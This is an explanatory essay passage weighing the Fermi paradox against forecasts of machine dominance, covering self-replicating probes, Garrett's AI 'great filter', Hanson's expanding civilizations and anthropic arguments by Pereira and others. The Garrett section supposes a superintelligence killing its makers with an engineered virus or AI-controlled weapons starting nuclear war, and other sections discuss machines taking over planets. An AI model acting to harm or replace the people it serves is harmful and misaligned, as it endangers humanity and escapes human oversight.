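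Tipler's argument needs only one self-reproducing machine, of the kind von Neumann described, attached to a rocket. Tipler (2007) explains in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* that with present rockets it would reach the nearest star in about 40,000 years. It would mine asteroids there, build copies of itself and send them to other stars. If each probe made two copies, the 37th generation would number more than 100 billion, about one for every star in the galaxy.

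Tipler estimates that the probes would reach every star in 100 million years, or in a few million if they flew at a tenth of the speed of light. The first figure looks too low, because a probe that takes 40,000 years to cover four light-years would need about a billion years to cross the galaxy. But that is only a tenth of the galaxy's age, so the correction doesn't defeat the argument. Since no probes are here, Tipler concludes that nobody in our galaxy ever built one. He thinks almost any civilization able to build one would have had a motive, such as exploring, making contact or escaping the death of its star.

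The absence of probes puts an upper limit on the number of civilizations multiplied by the chance that each one expands. If K civilizations have arisen in the galaxy and each had a chance q of launching such probes, the chance that none did is roughly e^(−qK). If, optimistically, a civilization arises every 100 years, 100 million have arisen in ten billion years. The absence of probes would then have at least a 5% chance only if q were below about one in 33 million. But if ours is the only civilization the galaxy has produced, the absence of probes is no evidence about q. It also doesn't count against machines that rule their own planet and stay there.

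Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, extends the argument to the whole universe. He considers any artificial "infection" that spreads from galaxy to galaxy and leaves no room for observers like us. If λ is the rate at which galaxies start infections, the fraction of the universe filled by now is:

fraction filled = 1 − e^(−kλ)

Here k depends on how fast the infections spread and when the first could have started. If they spread at a tenth of the speed of light and could have started 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have filled half the universe if one galaxy in a million had ever produced an infection. Close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would have been enough to fill half. In either case, if ten times as many galaxies had produced infections, they would have filled 99.9% of the universe.

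### Would anyone dare to build them?

Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build self-replicating probes, because copying errors could produce probes that consumed the galaxy. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, compares this danger with cancer. Filling the galaxy would take about 100 billion replications. A human body goes through about 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. If probes copied themselves no more reliably than cells do, the risk of a runaway probe would be about a hundred-thousandth of one person's risk of cancer.

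The comparison somewhat understates the danger of the probes. A body's immune system destroys many abnormal cells, but a faulty probe might be light-years from anything able to stop it. Still, Sagan and Newman's explanation works only if every civilization is wise, because even among 100 million civilizations, one reckless one would be enough to fill the galaxy with probes. Kipping cites the term "monocultural fallacy" for this weakness, explaining the silence by a choice that all civilizations would have to make.

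### Machines that stay at home

Advanced machines may not want to expand. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that people colonize new places because natural selection favored ancestors who took territory and left many descendants. Machines have no genes to pass on and can copy themselves easily, so this motive could disappear. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps taking new stars, with a "city-state", which stays near one star and makes better use of what it has.

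Communication delays give machines a reason to prefer the city-state. In a mind divided between two stars four light-years apart, one half would wait eight years for the other to answer a question. Machines may not need to leave for energy either. Fusion converts less than 1% of a star's mass into usable energy, and Ćirković notes that machines could get at least ten times as much from the gravity of a dead star or a black hole.

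These are good reasons to doubt that all machines expand, but they explain the empty sky less well. Machines could still seek more resources, which help with almost any goal. If even a few kinds of machine copied themselves and spread, they would soon outnumber the rest. Ćirković also expects city-states to watch the galaxy closely, using tiny interstellar probes and other instruments. His account therefore requires any probes here to be too small or too few for us to have noticed.

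### Quiet probes

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, thinks some machines would expand, but quietly. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) considers civilizations whose AI can run and extend industry in space with little help from living beings. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about as much as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometer near Earth in nine hours. A civilization that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the 10,000 or so nearest stars in 10,000 years.

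Ivliev argues that such probes would be cheap insurance against the loss of the home planet. A civilization should send them if pV > c, where p is the chance of a catastrophe at home in a given period, V is the value of surviving it and c is the cost of the program. The formula overstates the case for sending probes because it leaves out the chance that a backup would fail and the harm a faulty probe could do. But Ivliev's argument requires only some civilizations to decide to send them.

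He expects these probes to be small, to spend most of their time dormant and to leave inhabited planets alone. Astronomers would not see them from a distance, so the lack of visible galactic empires is only weak evidence against machine civilizations. But because the probes would be so cheap, at least a few should have reached the solar system if any old civilization could have sent them. He concludes that civilizations with this ability probably never arose within reach of us.

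This conclusion depends on how carefully people have looked. Ellery notes that we have explored the solar system only cursorily, and that the traces of a probe mining an asteroid would be hard to tell from the effects of natural processes. He suggests searching the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium or barium, which nuclear reactors could have left behind. We have better evidence about large structures, because several searches for the heat of stars enclosed by solar collectors have found none. We can be fairly sure that nobody has rebuilt the solar system, but we can't yet rule out a small defunct machine somewhere in it.

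### Machines too far away to see

Machines may also be spreading far away where we haven't seen them yet. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, call civilizations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. They estimate that such civilizations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

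The speed of expansion explains why we would not see such civilizations. If one started to expand a billion light-years from us, its first light would take a billion years to arrive, ignoring the expansion of the universe.

| Speed of expansion (fraction of light speed) | Time until it reaches us | Time during which we could see it coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 billion years | 1 billion years |
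| 0.9 | 1.11 billion years | 110 million years |
| 0.99 | 1.01 billion years | 10 million years |

If loud civilizations expand at close to the speed of light, anyone who could see one would probably have only a short time before it arrived. So most observers they haven't yet reached would see no sign of them.

The reason to believe in these civilizations is that humanity seems to have arrived early. If evolution needs six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing intelligence. Many stars will shine far longer than the Sun, so most intelligent life should appear in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by arguing that expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe, so intelligent life can evolve under an empty sky only before then.

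Hanson and colleagues used the silence to estimate the speed of expansion, so it can't also count as evidence for their model. The evidence has to come from how early we appeared, which is surprising only if intelligence evolved through hard steps and can arise on planets of small, long-lived stars. Mills and colleagues dispute the first assumption, and some astronomers doubt the second because such stars produce violent flares. If alien-controlled regions look only slightly different and expand more slowly, the model predicts long circular arcs in the sky, which astronomers could look for.

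The model also makes it awkward to expect machines both to take over and to expand. Suppose that loud civilizations develop from quiet ones that typically last a million years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that for even one other quiet civilization to have existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations can become loud. If most civilizations became expanding machines, we would almost certainly be the first in the galaxy.

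### Garrett's two explanations

The radio astronomer Michael Garrett has offered two explanations of the silence, with nearly opposite implications for machine dominance. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (Garrett 2024) proposes that AI destroys civilizations within 100 to 200 years of their becoming detectable. A "great filter" is a barrier that stops nearly all life from reaching the stage at which it spreads through space. Rival states might put AI in charge of weapons and accidentally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might kill its makers with an engineered virus. Settlements on other planets would offer some protection, but Garrett expects AI to develop much faster than space travel. If one new civilization appears every 100 years and each lasts 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains only one or two at a time.

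The obvious objection is that a machine able to destroy its makers could carry on without them. Garrett grants that machines would be well suited to space travel and might spread through the galaxy, but he takes the lack of any sign of them as further evidence for the filter. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that the limit of 100 to 200 years may apply only to the biological civilization, in which case searches should find the machines that replaced it. *We take it for granted that evolution supports expansion*, a LessWrong forum post, doubts that an AI would be aggressive enough to kill its makers and then never expand. Another post, *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox*, replies that hostile AIs may be unstable, for example because their goals contradict one another. This would explain the silence only if almost all hostile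 AIs were unstable.

The nuclear war version of the filter avoids the objection, because an AI that started a war before machines could run their own mines and power stations would be destroyed along with its makers. Machines would then never have dominated the planet, so this version would count against the whole forecast. In the virus version a superintelligence does take over, so that version would only make machine rule brief.

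In his 2025 paper, Garrett suggests instead that civilizations survive but soon become undetectable. He assumes that a civilization's technology grows exponentially from a starting level K₀:

K = K₀e^(αt)

The rate of growth, α, equals ln 2 divided by the doubling time. Solving for t gives the time it takes to reach any level K:

t = ln(K/K₀) / α

The detection window is the time it takes to get from the lowest level we can detect, Kmin, to the highest, Kmax, and K₀ cancels out:

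window = ln(Kmax/K₀)/α − ln(Kmin/K₀)/α = ln(Kmax/Kmin) / α

With Garrett's millionfold range, the logarithm is about 13.8. The last column again assumes one new civilization every 100 years.

| Doubling time | α (per year) | Window | Detectable civilizations in the galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0069 | 2,000 years | 20 |
| 25 years | 0.028 | 500 years | 5 |
| 5 years | 0.14 | 100 years | 1 |

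The window hardly depends on the guess of a million, since even a ratio of a trillion would only double it. It depends heavily on the doubling time, which is harder to justify. Garrett bases the two slower rates on the inventor Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge grew, but knowledge can double without making a planet harder to detect. In less than 50 years, Earth has replaced a few powerful broadcasting stations with billions of weak, directional devices, which fits the idea of a short window. Yet Garrett also cites simulations in which an advanced civilization could still detect the combined leakage from mobile networks and radar.

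The 2024 and 2025 papers start from the same silence and rate of new civilizations, and both arrive at one or two detectable civilizations at a time. The other civilizations are dead in the 2024 paper's explanation, while the 2025 paper's explanation allows for a galaxy full of thriving machines. If both explanations make the silence equally likely, it is not evidence for one over the other.

### What a silent sky can rule out

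A small calculation shows how much the silent sky can change the probabilities of different hypotheses. Suppose someone initially considers four hypotheses equally likely and assigns each a rough chance of producing the sky we see.

| Hypothesis | Chance of silence | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
| No other civilization has arisen nearby | 100% | 36% |
| AI ends civilizations within 200 years | 90% | 32% |
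| Machines last but we cannot detect them | 90% | 32% |
| Machines spread visibly through the galaxy | 1% | 0.4% |

The silence nearly rules out visible expansion and barely changes the relative probabilities of the other three hypotheses. Machine dominance is part of both the third and fourth hypotheses, so its total probability falls from about 50% to 32%, assuming AI also perishes under the second.

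If astronomers found a signal, defenders of undetectable machines could explain that too, by saying it came from a civilization that developed slowly or left a beacon running. But the probabilities a hypothesis gives to silence and to signals must add up to 100%. If it makes the two equally likely, it may still be true, but it gains no support from silence, and we should lower our confidence in it relative to a rival that firmly predicted silence.

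Garrett's model is a little less flexible, because it predicts that most civilizations we detect will be slow developers, which can be detected for longer. Finding a fast one would count against it. Ivliev predicts small artifacts in stable orbits or on the Moon, and a thorough search that found none would strengthen his claim that nobody nearby reached the necessary stage. Such predictions make these explanations more valuable than if they only fit the present silence.

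### Reasoning from one's own existence

The second observation is that we are biological. Using this as evidence requires a rule for deciding how surprising it is to be the kind of observer we are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were random members of some set of observers, called the reference class. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) gives an example. If 95% of people carry one version of a gene and 5% carry another, an untested person should be 95% confident of having the common version. Conversely, someone who knows only which version they have should guess that it is the common one.

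Toby Pereira applies this to minds. If superintelligent machines eventually make up nearly all the minds that ever exist, a random mind would almost certainly be one of them, and a human would be very untypical. We are human, so such a future is less likely than it would otherwise seem. He sets out the argument in three premises:

1. If we create one AI that surpasses the cleverest person by as much as that person surpasses a mouse, many more will follow.
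2. If there are many, they will account for most of the conscious experience that ever occurs.
3. Because we should expect to be typical, they probably do not account for most of it.

He concludes that we will probably not create such an AI, but he does not identify anything that would stop us. Creating one might be too difficult, or we might destroy ourselves first. Because he counts minds everywhere in the universe, his argument also allows for superintelligence on a few planets, as long as it does not outweigh human-like minds overall.

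A simple example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose two futures seem equally likely at first. In one, 200 billion people live in all and there are no machine minds. In the other, there are the same 200 billion people and also 19.8 trillion machine minds.

| | People only | Vast machine future |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Minds that ever exist | 200 billion | 20 trillion |
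| Chance that a random mind is human | 100% | 1% |
| Probability after learning that one is human | 99% | 1% |

Even someone who started out 99% sure of the machine future would end up at about 50%. The same reasoning applies without machines. If the second future instead contained 19.8 trillion more people, being among the first 200 billion would be just as surprising. Philosophers call that version the doomsday argument because it seems to show that humanity will end fairly soon.

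The example also concerns how many minds of each kind there are, not which of them are in charge. One machine could govern a planet of ten billion people, and a randomly chosen mind there would still almost certainly be human. Pereira's argument therefore counts against a future with very many machine minds, but not against every form of machine dominance.

### Mice, computers and the choice of reference class

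The conclusion depends on which minds are included in the reference class. If it contains only humans, everyone in it is human in both futures, so learning that one is human favors neither. The same is true if the class contains only those who wonder whether machines will take over, and the machines already know and so don't wonder. Pereira thinks a general question calls for the widest class, which includes every conscious being at any time or place.

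That choice creates a problem, because other animals vastly outnumber people, so by a simple count we are already untypical. Pereira responds by weighting each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it, just as water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land even though there are more countries than oceans. This would help explain why we are humans and not mice, but it would also make machine minds count for more, since each would be far larger than ours. He admits it is an open question whether human minds are large enough to make up for the number of animals. If they are not, the rule already fails for the minds we know about, and we have little reason to trust it about the future.

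Machines might not be conscious, in which case they would not belong to the class. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them. Pereira replies that neurons also fire without understanding, and that engineers could build a machine more like a brain. But one measure he suggests for the size of a mind comes from integrated information theory. Giulio Tononi, who invented the theory, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch have argued that ordinary digital computers would have almost no consciousness, however intelligent their programs. By that measure, such machines could dominate the world without making us untypical.

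Doubt about whether the machines would be conscious greatly weakens the argument. If there is a 50% chance that the machines in the second of the two futures are conscious, being human lowers the probability of that future from 50% to about 33%, not to 1%. Nearly all of that 33% is for futures in which the machines are not conscious, so our being human would count mostly against conscious machines and only a little against powerful machines in general.

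### The self-indication assumption

Many philosophers prefer a different rule, the self-indication assumption, which treats a person's existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers, in proportion to the number of observers. In the example, the machine future contains 100 times as many minds, so it gets 100 times the weight before anyone considers which kind of mind they are. Learning that one is human then divides that weight by 100, which returns the probability of each future to 50%.

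Pereira defends his reasoning with an example from John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. Someone who receives an emerald without knowing the century should bet on the later one, since 5,000 of the 5,003 recipients would win that bet. The example gives good reason to treat oneself as a random sample, even from people who live at different times. But both groups are certain to exist, so the self-indication assumption gives the same answer. The example does not support his reasoning about machine minds, because whether they will ever exist is the question in dispute.

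The self-indication assumption has a consequence that many people find as hard to accept as the doomsday argument. Suppose two theories of the universe fit all the physical evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher who accepts the assumption could be almost certain of that theory without waiting for an experiment. Bostrom called this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher.

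The choice between the two assumptions also affects what we can infer from the silent sky. Kipping points out that if infections had filled 99.9% of the universe, observers like us would exist only in the gaps, where the sky could look empty. Under the self-sampling assumption, finding ourselves in such a gap is therefore little evidence about how much of the universe machines have taken.

The self-indication assumption favors a universe that produces many observers, but if λ is high, machines leave them few places to live. If observers arise at a rate proportional to λ, the number who exist now is proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is largest when kλ = 1. At that point, infections have filled 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the universe. The assumption also predicts a crowded sky if nothing removed observers. Since the sky looks empty, those who accept the assumption need something that removes them.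 Spreading machines are one candidate, though Kipping warns that they are not the only one. By this reasoning, the silent sky is evidence for such machines, although Tipler used it to argue against them.
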